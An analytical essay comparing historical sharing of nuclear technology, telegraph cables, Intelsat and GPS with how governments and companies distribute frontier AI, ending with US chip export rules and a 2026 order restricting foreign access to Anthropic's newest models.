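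About 100 American nuclear bombs remain in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American troops guard them, and only the American president can release them, though a host country can refuse to let its aircraft drop them. Hosting gives a country a say in NATO's planning and some assurance that the United States would be involved in a war from the start.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

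The Soviet Union feared a German bomb as much as the United States feared a Chinese one, and in the 1960s the two rivals worked together to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons. The resulting Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes only five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear material.

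In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A country can tell if it receives no technology, but the promise on disarmament has no deadline, and more than 50 years later all five nuclear powers still have their weapons. Almost every country joined anyway. Most did not want a bomb or could not have built one, and many allies of the United States already had its protection. India, Pakistan and Israel did not join, and they built weapons.

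### Which states help others build a bomb

The Soviet Union's nuclear help to China looks odd because it strengthened a large neighbor. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, asked when states give such help. He compiled data on transfers of what he calls sensitive assistance from 1951 to 2000: help with designing weapons, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. According to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, the possible suppliers included states that had mastered only part of the process, and the possible recipients were all states without nuclear weapons.

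States were less likely to share nuclear technology with much weaker countries, and more likely to share it with countries that had an enemy in common with them. They were also less likely to share it with anyone if they depended on a superpower for protection. Economic motives had little effect. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) adds that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to share it.

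France's assistance to Israel from 1959 fits these findings well. France had learned at Suez in 1956 that it could no longer invade countries in the Middle East at will, so an Israeli bomb did not restrict France much, but it did worry Egypt, which was supporting the rebellion against French rule in Algeria.

Kroenig's companion study, *Importing the Bomb*, tested whether such help makes countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. It compared the yearly risk of acquisition across 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, taking account of wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Sensitive assistance multiplied the risk by about eight overall, and by a little more than four among the 18 countries that had weapons programs.

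These estimates depend on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. Twelve countries received it altogether, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, which have never built a bomb. The estimates also depend on the definition of sensitive assistance. Wellerstein (2012), reviewing *Exporting the Bomb*, points out that the definition excludes Britain's part in the Manhattan Project, although the Americans essentially accepted that this would lead to a British weapon. He also doubts that Pakistan's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea followed a national strategy, since the individuals who arranged them may have wanted money.

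### Whether civilian aid spreads weapons

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to study civilian nuclear help, such as training scientists and supplying reactors. Countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb. His 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, found that this risk rose as countries accumulated aid, particularly if they then went through an international crisis. A government that already has trained physicists and a reactor can more easily respond to a threat by pursuing nuclear weapons.

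Some of the link between aid and weapons may come from the recipients' intentions rather than from the aid. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor, and Fuhrmann's earlier research found that countries already pursuing weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology.

Miller, by contrast, found that countries generating nuclear electricity or building power reactors were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that had a weapons program, those with nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller argues that a power program gives a country the skills to make a bomb but also makes the country easier to catch and punish, because foreign suppliers and inspectors visit its plants and sanctions could cut off its fuel.

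Both could be right, because they measured different things. The reactors in India and Iran that contributed to weapons work were research reactors, which provide training and plutonium but no electricity, so a country loses little if its supplier leaves. A country that gets a tenth of its electricity from imported fuel has much more to lose. If so, the safest way to share a dangerous technology is to make the recipient depend on the supplier, which also gives the supplier the most power.

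### Keeping allies from the bomb

In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that the United States spent decades trying to stop friends as well as enemies from getting nuclear weapons, even though nuclear-armed allies would have strengthened its side against the Soviet Union and paid for their own defense. He thinks scholars have given this goal too little attention because they have explained American policy mainly as an effort to contain the Soviet Union and open up the world economy.

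On this view, the United States used treaties, sanctions, arms sales and promises of protection partly to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, Washington warned that the purchase would put their whole alliance at risk, and South Korea canceled it. The United States also twice pressed Taiwan to end its weapons program. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and their dependence on it gave Washington leverage if they changed their minds.

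Kroenig (2010) explains why a powerful country would care so much about the spread of nuclear weapons. A state that has them is hard to invade or threaten, even for a superpower. An ally with its own arsenal also depends less on its protector, which then loses influence over it. *Importing the Bomb* found that countries allied with a nuclear power were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the evidence for this was weaker than the evidence that nuclear assistance made countries more likely to acquire them.

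The United States sometimes compromised on this aim. Sigal (2011), reviewing *Exporting the Bomb*, notes that American intelligence detected Israel's program in 1958 and that Kennedy settled for brief, Israeli-controlled visits to the site. In the 1980s Washington wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan more than it wanted to stop a Pakistani bomb. Gavin's argument explains what the United States preferred, but an ally that was useful or determined enough could still develop nuclear weapons.

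### Europe's doubts

The United States promises to risk nuclear war to protect its allies, and Europeans have doubted that promise since Soviet missiles could first reach the United States. French President Charles de Gaulle told Kennedy in 1961 that he doubted America would trade New York for Paris, and France kept its own nuclear weapons under its own command.

The doubts grew sharply when Donald Trump returned to office. In February 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to become Germany's chancellor, said that Europe should discuss whether French and British weapons could help protect Germany. Poland's prime minister told parliament in March that his country should look into nuclear options. In July Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. In January 2026 Trump threatened several European allies with tariffs over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member.

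In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would build more warheads and might temporarily station nuclear-armed aircraft in allied countries. But he insisted that only the French president would decide whether to use the weapons. France was offering its neighbors the kind of protection it had refused to rely on in the 1960s. Britain ordered American aircraft so that it could join NATO's arrangement for carrying American bombs, which will increase its dependence on Washington.

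### Protection without control

Nuclear-armed states have been much more willing to share the benefits of their technology than control over it:

| What they shared | Who received it | Who decides on its use |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Dozens of allies | The protector |
| Bombs on allied bases | A few NATO members | The American president, with the host able to refuse its aircraft |
| Reactors and fuel | Many countries, including some rivals' allies | The recipient, under inspection and while fuel lasts |
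| Weapon designs | Mainly Britain after 1958 | The recipient |
| Plants for making bomb material | China, Israel, Pakistan and a few others | The recipient |

Nuclear powers shared more with partners that had their own capability. Britain got little between 1946 and 1958, when it was loyal but had less to offer, and India got civilian nuclear trade despite building weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Allies that didn't build nuclear weapons got protection and, in some cases, a seat on a committee. An ally that wanted a share in a transformative AI might conclude that the best way to get it is to start building its own. The country that held the AI would then have the same reason to discourage that ally as the United States had to discourage South Korea's nuclear weapons program.

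Nuclear weapons, however, have hardly any commercial value, so no American company lost customers when Congress refused to share weapon designs. A company with a transformative AI would lose many sales if its government blocked foreign access to the system. Wide access to AI is therefore more likely than wide access to nuclear weapons.

Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate for uranium than for AI. Fuhrmann notes that power reactors can use uranium enriched to 2–3%, while weapons need about 90%. The line is imperfect, since a country that can enrich uranium to 2–3% has done much of the work of reaching 90%, but inspectors can measure enrichment. One AI model, however, might design both medicines and weapons. To share it for just one of these purposes, a government would have to control what users asked the model to do, which it can do far more reliably if the model stays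 on the government's own computers.

An AI model's weights are harder to protect than a bomb because they can be copied. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build a reactor, and they took four years to produce a bomb. Someone who stole a copy of a model's weights could use them within hours if they had enough suitable chips. The theft would also be harder to detect. Inspectors can discover that plutonium is missing by weighing a country's stock, but they couldn't detect a copied file this way because the original stays in place.

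A small nuclear arsenal can also protect a country from an enemy with a much larger arsenal. Britain and France each have a few hundred warheads at most and Russia has thousands, yet Russia has to fear the few that would get through. A second-best AI may offer no such protection if the best one can defeat it. An ally that built its own AI might therefore gain less independence and bargaining power than Britain did with its bomb.

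## Cables, satellites and GPS: sharing a service while keeping control

The countries that built telegraph cables, communications satellites and GPS wanted the whole world to use them, whereas nuclear powers kept their most important technology from almost everyone. The builders of these networks usually let foreigners use them but kept ownership of the equipment and made the decisions about it themselves. A government could do the same with a transformative AI by running it in its own data centers and answering requests from abroad.

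Such a government would have several selfish reasons to want foreign users. They may pay for the service, or at least buy equipment from the government's companies. As they build products around the network, its technical design becomes the standard, and competitors find it harder to attract customers. Countries that benefit from the service may also be friendlier to the government. And if their messages or payments pass through its equipment, the government can read or stop them. That power grows with each new user, because there is more to read and fewer people remain outside the network.

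### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a supply or network point that others depend on and that one state can close. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain why global networks tend to produce them. A bank gains more from joining a messaging system with 10,000 members than one with 100, so new members join the system that most others already use. Companies also save money by sending traffic through a few central points, or hubs. Once a hub is established, members can't easily leave it unless many others leave with them.

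Businesses build hubs to be efficient, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. The government can also deny someone the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. They call using networks in these ways "weaponized interdependence". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it by its purpose of gaining an advantage in bargaining. It doesn't work in a market like the world oil trade, which has many sellers and no single hub.

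SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, has shown both effects. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly to avoid depending on one New York bank's system. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions were using it to send more than 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1992 SWIFT refused to share its records with an international anti-money-laundering body. But after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT found it hard to refuse because it kept a copy in Virginia, and the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorists' money.

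In 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks, and the European Union then ordered it to disconnect them. Iran made getting back into the network a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. When Trump left that agreement in 2018, the EU opposed a new cutoff, but SWIFT removed important Iranian banks anyway under the threat of American sanctions. The United States does not own SWIFT, which is based near Brussels, but it got its way because SWIFT's members needed access to American finance.

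A government with jurisdiction over a hub can exploit it only if it has suitable laws and agencies. The United States had at least as much influence over the internet as over payments, but Farrell and Newman found that it rarely ordered internet companies to cut other countries off. It had few legal means to do this, and successive presidents thought an open internet helped both democracy and American business. They were much less restrained about surveillance. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, said "This is a home game for us" about the amount of foreign data passing through the United States.

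Using a chokepoint also encourages other countries to avoid it. When Western governments talked about disconnecting Russia from SWIFT in 2014, President Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". By the time the EU disconnected several large Russian banks in 2022, Russia had its own messaging system, although few foreign banks had joined. Farrell and Newman think the United States has more to fear from its European allies leaving, because they control some hubs and could more credibly build replacements. After the 2018 dispute over Iran, Germany's foreign minister called for European payment channels that Washington could not block.

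### Britain's telegraph cables

British companies laid most of the world's undersea telegraph cables in the second half of the nineteenth century and carried messages for anyone who paid. The empire gave them places to bring cables ashore on every continent. They laid so many that, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and five to isolate South Africa. The companies also owned most of the equipment for cutting and repairing cables.

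Before dawn on August 5, 1914, the day after Britain declared war on Germany, the cable ship Alert left Dover. The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* recounts that within hours the ship had cut almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world. Censors were already posted in cable offices from Hong Kong to Malta. In Britain, 180 censors handled 50,000 messages a day, and another 400 worked at 120 stations overseas. They examined 80 million messages during the war.

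Germany had lost its own cables and had to use other countries'. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram offering Mexico territory in the United States if Mexico joined the war on Germany's side. The message traveled on an American diplomatic line that the US government had let Germany use, and that line passed through Britain. British codebreakers read the telegram, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war. The British government took care to hide how it had obtained the text, because its codebreakers had found it by reading a neutral country's traffic.

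Britain found it harder to cut off trade than to read messages. Before the war, British planners had wanted to use the country's hold on communications, shipping and finance to wreck the German economy. The historian Nicholas Lambert, whose research Farrell and Newman cite, argues that the government abandoned the most drastic measures within weeks because they were also hurting British business and angering the United States. Reading messages did little visible harm to anyone Britain needed, and the government kept doing it throughout the war.

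Other countries had already seen the danger of depending on British cables before 1914. Germany laid its own cables and invested in long-distance radio, which Britain could overhear but could not cut. The United States, by then Britain's ally, reached a similar conclusion after the war. In 1919 the US Navy helped create the radio company RCA so that a British company, Marconi, would not control American radio links with the rest of the world. Britain had used its network effectively in the war, but both allies and enemies were now less willing to depend on it.

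### Intelsat's votes

Communications satellites gave the United States the chance to build a worldwide network of its own. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the satellites, and COMSAT managed it.

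Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar organization for AI and describes the terms of Intelsat membership. Members contributed capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they received the service, a share of the profits and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. They could also own the ground stations on their territory. A member's companies could expect contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if their prices and quality were competitive.

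Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long-distance domestic calls as well as international ones, so calls between Hawaii and the mainland raised the American share. The United States began with just over 60% of the votes. Later members could together receive at most 17%, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion as they joined. This left the United States with at least 50.5%, enough to block any proposal and to pass ordinary ones alone.

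Fourteen kinds of important decision required 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then outvote a united Europe, but only if all three of the other allies voted with it.

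Members made most decisions unanimously. That could mean the rules forced the United States to compromise, or that its allies saw little point in resisting. Either way, the United States shared real power, because its allies had votes it could not override on important questions and received technical knowledge it could not take back.

The United States kept control of launches, however, because no other member could launch large satellites. When France and West Germany asked it to launch their Symphonie communications satellites in the 1970s, it agreed on condition that the two countries did not use them commercially, which would have competed with Intelsat. The experience strengthened the case for Ariane, the European rocket that later took much of the world's commercial launch business.

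### Renegotiation from the start

The Europeans accepted a weak position in 1964 because the agreements were temporary. The agreements obliged the United States to open talks on permanent terms and guaranteed all members a say in policy under the new arrangements. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would let the Europeans bargain from a stronger position later, so the American negotiators tried to make the temporary period last as long as possible.

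The talks began in February 1969 and took more than two years. Japan and Australia suggested the compromise on which the final text was based. That text took effect in February 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT also had to hand over management to Intelsat by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the original agreements had ruled out.

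The United States accepted this loss of influence because it had already made the decisions it cared about most and still needed other countries' traffic and ground stations. It had wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and need only simple ground stations, and by 1969 Intelsat had used them to reach every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought describes the bargain as trading long-term influence for speed and early control.

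A government with a transformative AI might find that trade less attractive. The early choice of satellite type mattered for years, but it did not make the American lead permanent. If early control of an AI let its owner extend its lead, the owner would be stronger in the second round of talks than in the first. Its partners would then have been wrong to accept poor early terms in the hope of better ones later.

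### Why the United States did not build it alone

The United States had the technology and the money for its own satellite network. COMSAT raised $200 million when it first sold shares, and it had ordered the first satellite before the 1964 agreements. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. The US government had publicly committed itself to a joint project without consulting them.

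The United States' main reason was the Cold War. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted an achievement in a field where the United States was ahead. Officials also hoped to spread American culture in poorer countries and keep them from becoming communist. A network that the United States had imposed would have been poor propaganda.

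They also worried about AT&T, which controlled most US telephone service and planned a network of satellites in lower orbits. The network might have been ready sooner, but it required expensive ground stations, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve countries with few telephones. A joint system let the government choose a design that suited its foreign policy and armed forces.

The United States needed some foreign consent in any case. Other countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them, and an international body in which every country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies. But the United States avoided negotiating with most of those countries about Intelsat itself. It kept the talks away from the United Nations because it expected poorer countries to demand equal votes and the Soviet Union to cause delays. The countries whose loyalty it most wanted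 to win had no part in writing the original rules.

Intelsat worked well for the United States. The Soviet alternative, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat had a near monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. Then domestic and regional satellites began to take its customers, and fiber-optic cables did the same in the 1990s. Competition forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries, and because its rules required it to charge all members the same, poor countries got the lower prices too.

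Rich members saw little reason to keep paying for this arrangement. The United States had been generous with satellites for much the same reason it had funded the Marshall Plan, which was to compete with the Soviet Union. Once the Cold War ended, it cared much less about using satellites to win over poor countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### Free GPS, with the accuracy reduced

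GPS satellites broadcast the time, and a receiver works out its position by comparing signals from at least four of them. Unlike someone using a cable or a telephone satellite, the receiver sends nothing back, so the United States cannot tell who is using GPS, and another billion users would not add to the cost of the satellites.

The US military launched the first GPS satellite in 1978, mainly for its own use. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, and President Reagan promised to let civilians use the system free of charge. But the military kept the accurate signal for itself and deliberately added errors to the public one. This feature, called Selective Availability, meant a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 meters instead of 10 to 20.

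Users found a way to correct the errors deliberately added to the GPS signal. A ground station at a precisely known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a system for ships, so one part of the government was removing errors that another part had added.

President Clinton promised in 1996 to stop degrading GPS signals within ten years, and he did so on May 1, 2000. Officials explained in the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000) that the military had wanted to be able to block GPS in a war zone before it improved the signal everywhere else, and had completed the final tests that February. It could now deny the signal to an enemy in the Balkans, for example, without affecting drivers in Berlin. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton added that the change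 would benefit transport safety, science and business around the world.

Competition from foreign systems may have influenced the decision, although an official told reporters that it was "not really a driver". The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) describes talks in 1998 in which American negotiators tried to persuade Europe to adopt GPS as the global standard. If Europe did so, they said, the United States would consider declaring that it intended to end the added errors, keep the signal free and give notice before withdrawing it. RCR Wireless News' *White House may relax GPS policy to improve accuracy* also reported that the administration did not want to lose its leadership to Galileo, the planned European system.

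But Clinton made his promise in 1996, before Europe had a serious plan for Galileo. Competition might explain why the United States acted six years before its deadline, but not why it set a deadline at all. The development of regional jamming explains both why the United States waited so long and why it finished early, so the official account is probably right about the main cause, even if it is incomplete.

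In 2007 the US government decided to buy new GPS satellites that could not add errors to the public signal. Its web page *Selective Availability* says that this made permanent its 2000 decision to stop adding them. The promise was unusually credible because the new satellites would lack the equipment needed to break it. The United States kept control of GPS, however, because it could still jam the signal in a region of its choice.

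### Why Europe and China paid for something free

In 1998 the European Commission asked the United States for joint ownership of a future satellite navigation system and a full part in controlling it. The Americans refused, mainly for military reasons. They would consider giving Europe a role in civilian operations if it accepted GPS as the standard, as Japan already had. Russia offered Europe joint ownership of a system based on its GLONASS satellites, but Europe decided to build Galileo and leave it open to partners.

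The Commission's paper gives three reasons for the decision. Aircraft and ships would increasingly depend on satellite navigation that Europe did not control. The United States might start charging for GPS, and by then Europe could not quickly build an alternative. European companies also wanted part of a market that the Commission thought could be worth €40 billion by 2005. An EU official quoted in Nextgov's *EU to launch homegrown satellite navigation system* (1999) dismissed GPS as "a military solution and system". The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the main reason.

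Galileo was expected to cost between $2.4 billion and $3.2 billion. That was cheap as insurance against losing GPS, which the United States provided for free. *China's BeiDou* (Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden, 2023) cites an American estimate that losing GPS could cost the US economy up to $1 billion a day. At that rate, a country's losses would match Galileo's expected price in about three days. Galileo ended up costing several times what was expected, and it did not begin providing services until 2016.

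The United States also wanted to be able to jam Galileo, to stop an enemy from using it safely in a war with the United States. One of Galileo's planned signals overlapped with a new military GPS signal, so American forces could not have blocked it without disrupting their own navigation. After several years of argument, the EU agreed in 2004 to change the design, and Europe could still have its own system.

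China had even more reason to worry, because it might fight the United States. *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson, 2017) repeats a retired Chinese general's account of the 1995–1996 crisis, when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait. He said the army lost track of some of them and concluded that someone had disrupted GPS. He called this "an unforgettable humiliation" and said it had convinced the army to build its own system, whatever the price.

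The general may have exaggerated the importance of the crisis. China had begun work on its own system, BeiDou, in 1994, and its army had regarded reliance on foreign navigation as a weakness since the mid-1980s. But the fear was reasonable, because the United States openly said in 2000 that it could block GPS in a war zone. China had spent about $2.6 billion on BeiDou by 2012 and planned to spend another $6.4–8 billion by 2020, when the system achieved global coverage.

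The United States could safely give everyone else a good GPS signal because it could jam GPS in a single region. But countries that might lose the signal worried most about that ability, so better accuracy did not keep Europe or China from building alternatives.

GPS has not lost many users to these systems. Most new receivers work with several at once, because the extra hardware costs very little and the combination is more reliable. Wilson cites a 2015 survey in which nearly 60% of receiver models could use at least two systems, always including GPS. But the United States can no longer leave others without navigation by blocking GPS alone.

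China's BeiDou system now competes with GPS for influence. China has signed BeiDou agreements with many countries, beginning with Thailand in 2013, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation*. Sewall and her colleagues report that BeiDou is now the most accurate and accessible system in several regions, and that China offers it alongside the telecommunications equipment and infrastructure it sells abroad.

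### Whether sharing a service costs little

GPS seems to support the idea that an owner can share a service for almost nothing. In 2000, the US government was spending about $500 million a year to operate and maintain it. Sewall and colleagues cite an estimate that GPS brought the US economy $1.4 trillion in benefits between 1984 and 2017. At $500 million a year, those 34 years would have cost $17 billion, or a little over 1% of the benefits.

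That comparison leaves out the cost of developing the system, and most of the benefits came from Americans' own use of it. The United States could in principle have encrypted the signal and given only Americans the key, so it gained much less than $1.4 trillion from letting foreigners in. The gain was mainly goodwill and foreign sales. In 2012, American companies had 31% of the world market for navigation equipment and services, more than those of any other country. Even a modest gain was worth having, though, because extra users added nothing to the running costs.

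The main drawback of sharing GPS was military. A free signal can guide an enemy's missiles as well as a farmer's tractor, so the United States had to develop ways to block it. Sharing its cables cost Britain even less money, because foreign customers paid for them, and the cables also let Britain see other countries' business. Intelsat's members shared the expense of the satellites, but the United States had to accept limits on its control. In each case the owner gave up little money but risked or surrendered some of its advantage over other states.

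Serving AI to foreigners takes more resources than sharing GPS, because every request uses computing time and electricity. If a typical user cost $20 a year to serve, a billion foreign users would cost $20 billion, whereas a billion more GPS users cost nothing. Users who paid more than $20 would make the service profitable, as foreign customers did for cable companies. But users in poor countries might be unable to pay, and while chips were scarce, even paying foreigners would compete for them with users at home.

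A foreign company can also train its own model on a shared AI's answers. GPS does not carry this risk, because nobody can learn to build a satellite from its signal. The AI's owner can limit the number of requests or refuse suspicious ones, but this makes the service less useful to honest customers too.

### AI from a data center

An AI in a data center would give its owner more ways to watch and exclude people than any of these networks did:

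| Service | Cost of another user | What the owner can learn | How the owner can cut users off |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cables | Small, and the user pays | The contents of messages | Stop their messages or cut their cables |
| SWIFT | Small, and the user pays | Who pays whom | Disconnect their banks |
| GPS | None | Almost nothing | Jam the signal in a region |
| AI in data centers | Computing for every request | The contents of requests | Refuse a person, a country or a kind of task |

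A ministry that asked a foreign AI to help it prepare for trade talks would reveal its aims, its fears and the least it would accept, which is more than most telegrams gave away. The AI's owner could also have the AI read the requests, whereas Britain needed nearly 600 censors to examine the world's messages. In 2019, Farrell and Newman already described cloud computing companies as central hubs, and cited an estimate that 70% of the world's web traffic passed through northern Virginia.

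The owner could also make the service worse for some users without telling them. Selective Availability was public knowledge, and anyone at a known location could measure the error. Foreign engineers would find it much harder to notice that an AI was giving them slightly worse designs than it gave engineers at home. Comparing its answers with another AI's would help only if the other AI was about as good.

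AI is a weaker hub in other ways. A hospital can use an AI that no other hospital has, whereas a bank needs the payment network that other banks use. Most software that uses one model can also switch to another with modest changes, much as a navigation receiver can switch from GPS to Galileo. If several countries offered models of similar quality, none of them would have much control over users. Some users could also run models with published weights on their own computers. A transformative AI would therefore be a chokepoint mainly if it were far better than every alternative.

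How long the owner of a transformative AI kept its advantage would depend on how fast others could catch up. Europe took 17 years to get from the Commission's proposal to the first Galileo services, and China took 26 years to build a global system. They could wait because GPS was changing slowly and kept working in the meantime. A transformative AI might improve much faster, and its owner could withdraw it.

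The most important difference between Intelsat and GPS is probably military. Armed forces had separate satellites for their secret communications, so the United States could give its allies votes in Intelsat without giving them a say in its defense. GPS satellites broadcast both the civilian and the military signals, and the United States refused to share control of them. The two decisions were more than 30 years apart, and the end of the Cold War may also have made the United States less interested in sharing. But in its account of the talks, the Commission gives military concerns as the main reason for the refusal.

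A transformative AI would be more like GPS than Intelsat in that its civilian and military uses would be hard to separate. Its owner could offer foreigners a restricted version, as the United States did with the public GPS signal. But a foreign government that could vote on how the model was trained or who could use it would also have some influence over the owner's armed forces. The GPS precedent suggests that the owner would offer the service widely but not share the votes.

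Forethought points out that the allies that supply American AI companies with chips and chipmaking machines have more to bargain with than allies had over Intelsat or GPS. The United States needed little foreign technology to build Intelsat, and when Europe asked for a share in the control of GPS, its only threat was to build a rival system that was many years away.

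## How the United States and China have distributed frontier AI

American companies build the strongest AI models and design the best AI chips, so the US government has had to decide which foreigners may have them. The Biden administration ranked countries by how much it trusted them. The Trump administration dropped the ranking and promised to sell American AI worldwide, but in June 2026 it barred every foreigner from Anthropic's two newest models. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download. Both governments already treat access to these systems as a matter of national security, though none of them is a transformative AI.

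### Biden's three tiers

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted the world's buyers of advanced AI chips into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost as many as they liked. China, Russia and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country, including Poland, Israel, India and the Gulf states, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027, though buyers who met strict security conditions could get more.

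A government in the middle tier could double its chip limit by agreeing to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe the same kind of trade, but with aid offered instead of chips.

The rule also favored users at home. An American cloud company with general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and the top tier combined. It could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could therefore place up to 250,000 in the middle tier as a whole, but only 70,000 in a middle-tier country such as India.

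The rule put model weights under American export controls for the first time. It restricted where companies could send the unpublished weights of models trained with very large amounts of computing. It did not cover published weights or stop foreigners from using American models over the internet. People almost anywhere could therefore benefit from the best models, but few outside the United States and its closest allies could hold the weights.

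The middle tier included 17 of the EU's 27 members, and both the European Commission and the Polish government objected. Nvidia, which wanted to sell its chips freely, campaigned against the rule. The Trump administration withdrew it on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

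### Trump's sales abroad

Trump toured the Gulf that week and announced plans with the United Arab Emirates for a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi. According to press reports, the UAE would be able to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times as many as the old limit would have allowed over almost three years. In return, it promised to finance American data centers at least as large as its own. The first approvals, in November, were much smaller, with the Commerce Department letting the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain buy up to 35,000 chips each.

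Biden's officials ranked the UAE below Denmark and New Zealand because they trusted it less. The Trump administration gave more weight to the UAE's money than to that ranking.

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips and data storage to models and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government supports the ones it chooses with loans and diplomacy. The administration argued in its AI Action Plan that turning foreign buyers away would be an "unforced error", because they would go to America's rivals instead. Backer (2025), in *Reflections on "'Accelerating American Exports'*, summed up the message as American AI being "open for business". Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, delivered it to a meeting of Asian and Pacific ministers in August.

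As with American food aid, domestic companies supply the program's goods and profit from the policy. The program also gives the government a reason to want many foreign users, as the builders of cables and satellites wanted them.

The administration also allowed chip sales to its main rival, China. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, and that the US government would take 25%. Rules published in January 2026 limited H200 sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers and required sellers to certify that Americans could get enough of the chips.

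American officials defended these chip sales on the grounds of relative gains. They argued that if Chinese companies could buy good American chips, Huawei would lose the customers it needed to catch up. Concern about relative gains can justify either allowing or refusing the sales, depending on whether the chips help Chinese AI developers more than their absence would help Chinese chipmakers.

A Senate proposal would have required chipmakers to offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to China and other restricted countries. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2025.

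### The order of June 12

Until June 2026, these controls mostly concerned chips. Foreigners could use American models if the companies were willing to serve them. Anthropic had shared even a model with unusual hacking ability, Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 institutions in 15 countries so that they could look for flaws in software, according to Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera report. In June, Anthropic followed with two stronger models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the second of which was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse.

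On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this use of the law an escalation. Companies would now have to consider checking their users' nationality.

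Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, Americans included, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It said its other models would not be affected. Foreigners therefore lost the newest technology and kept the older versions. A government might ration a much more powerful AI in the same way.

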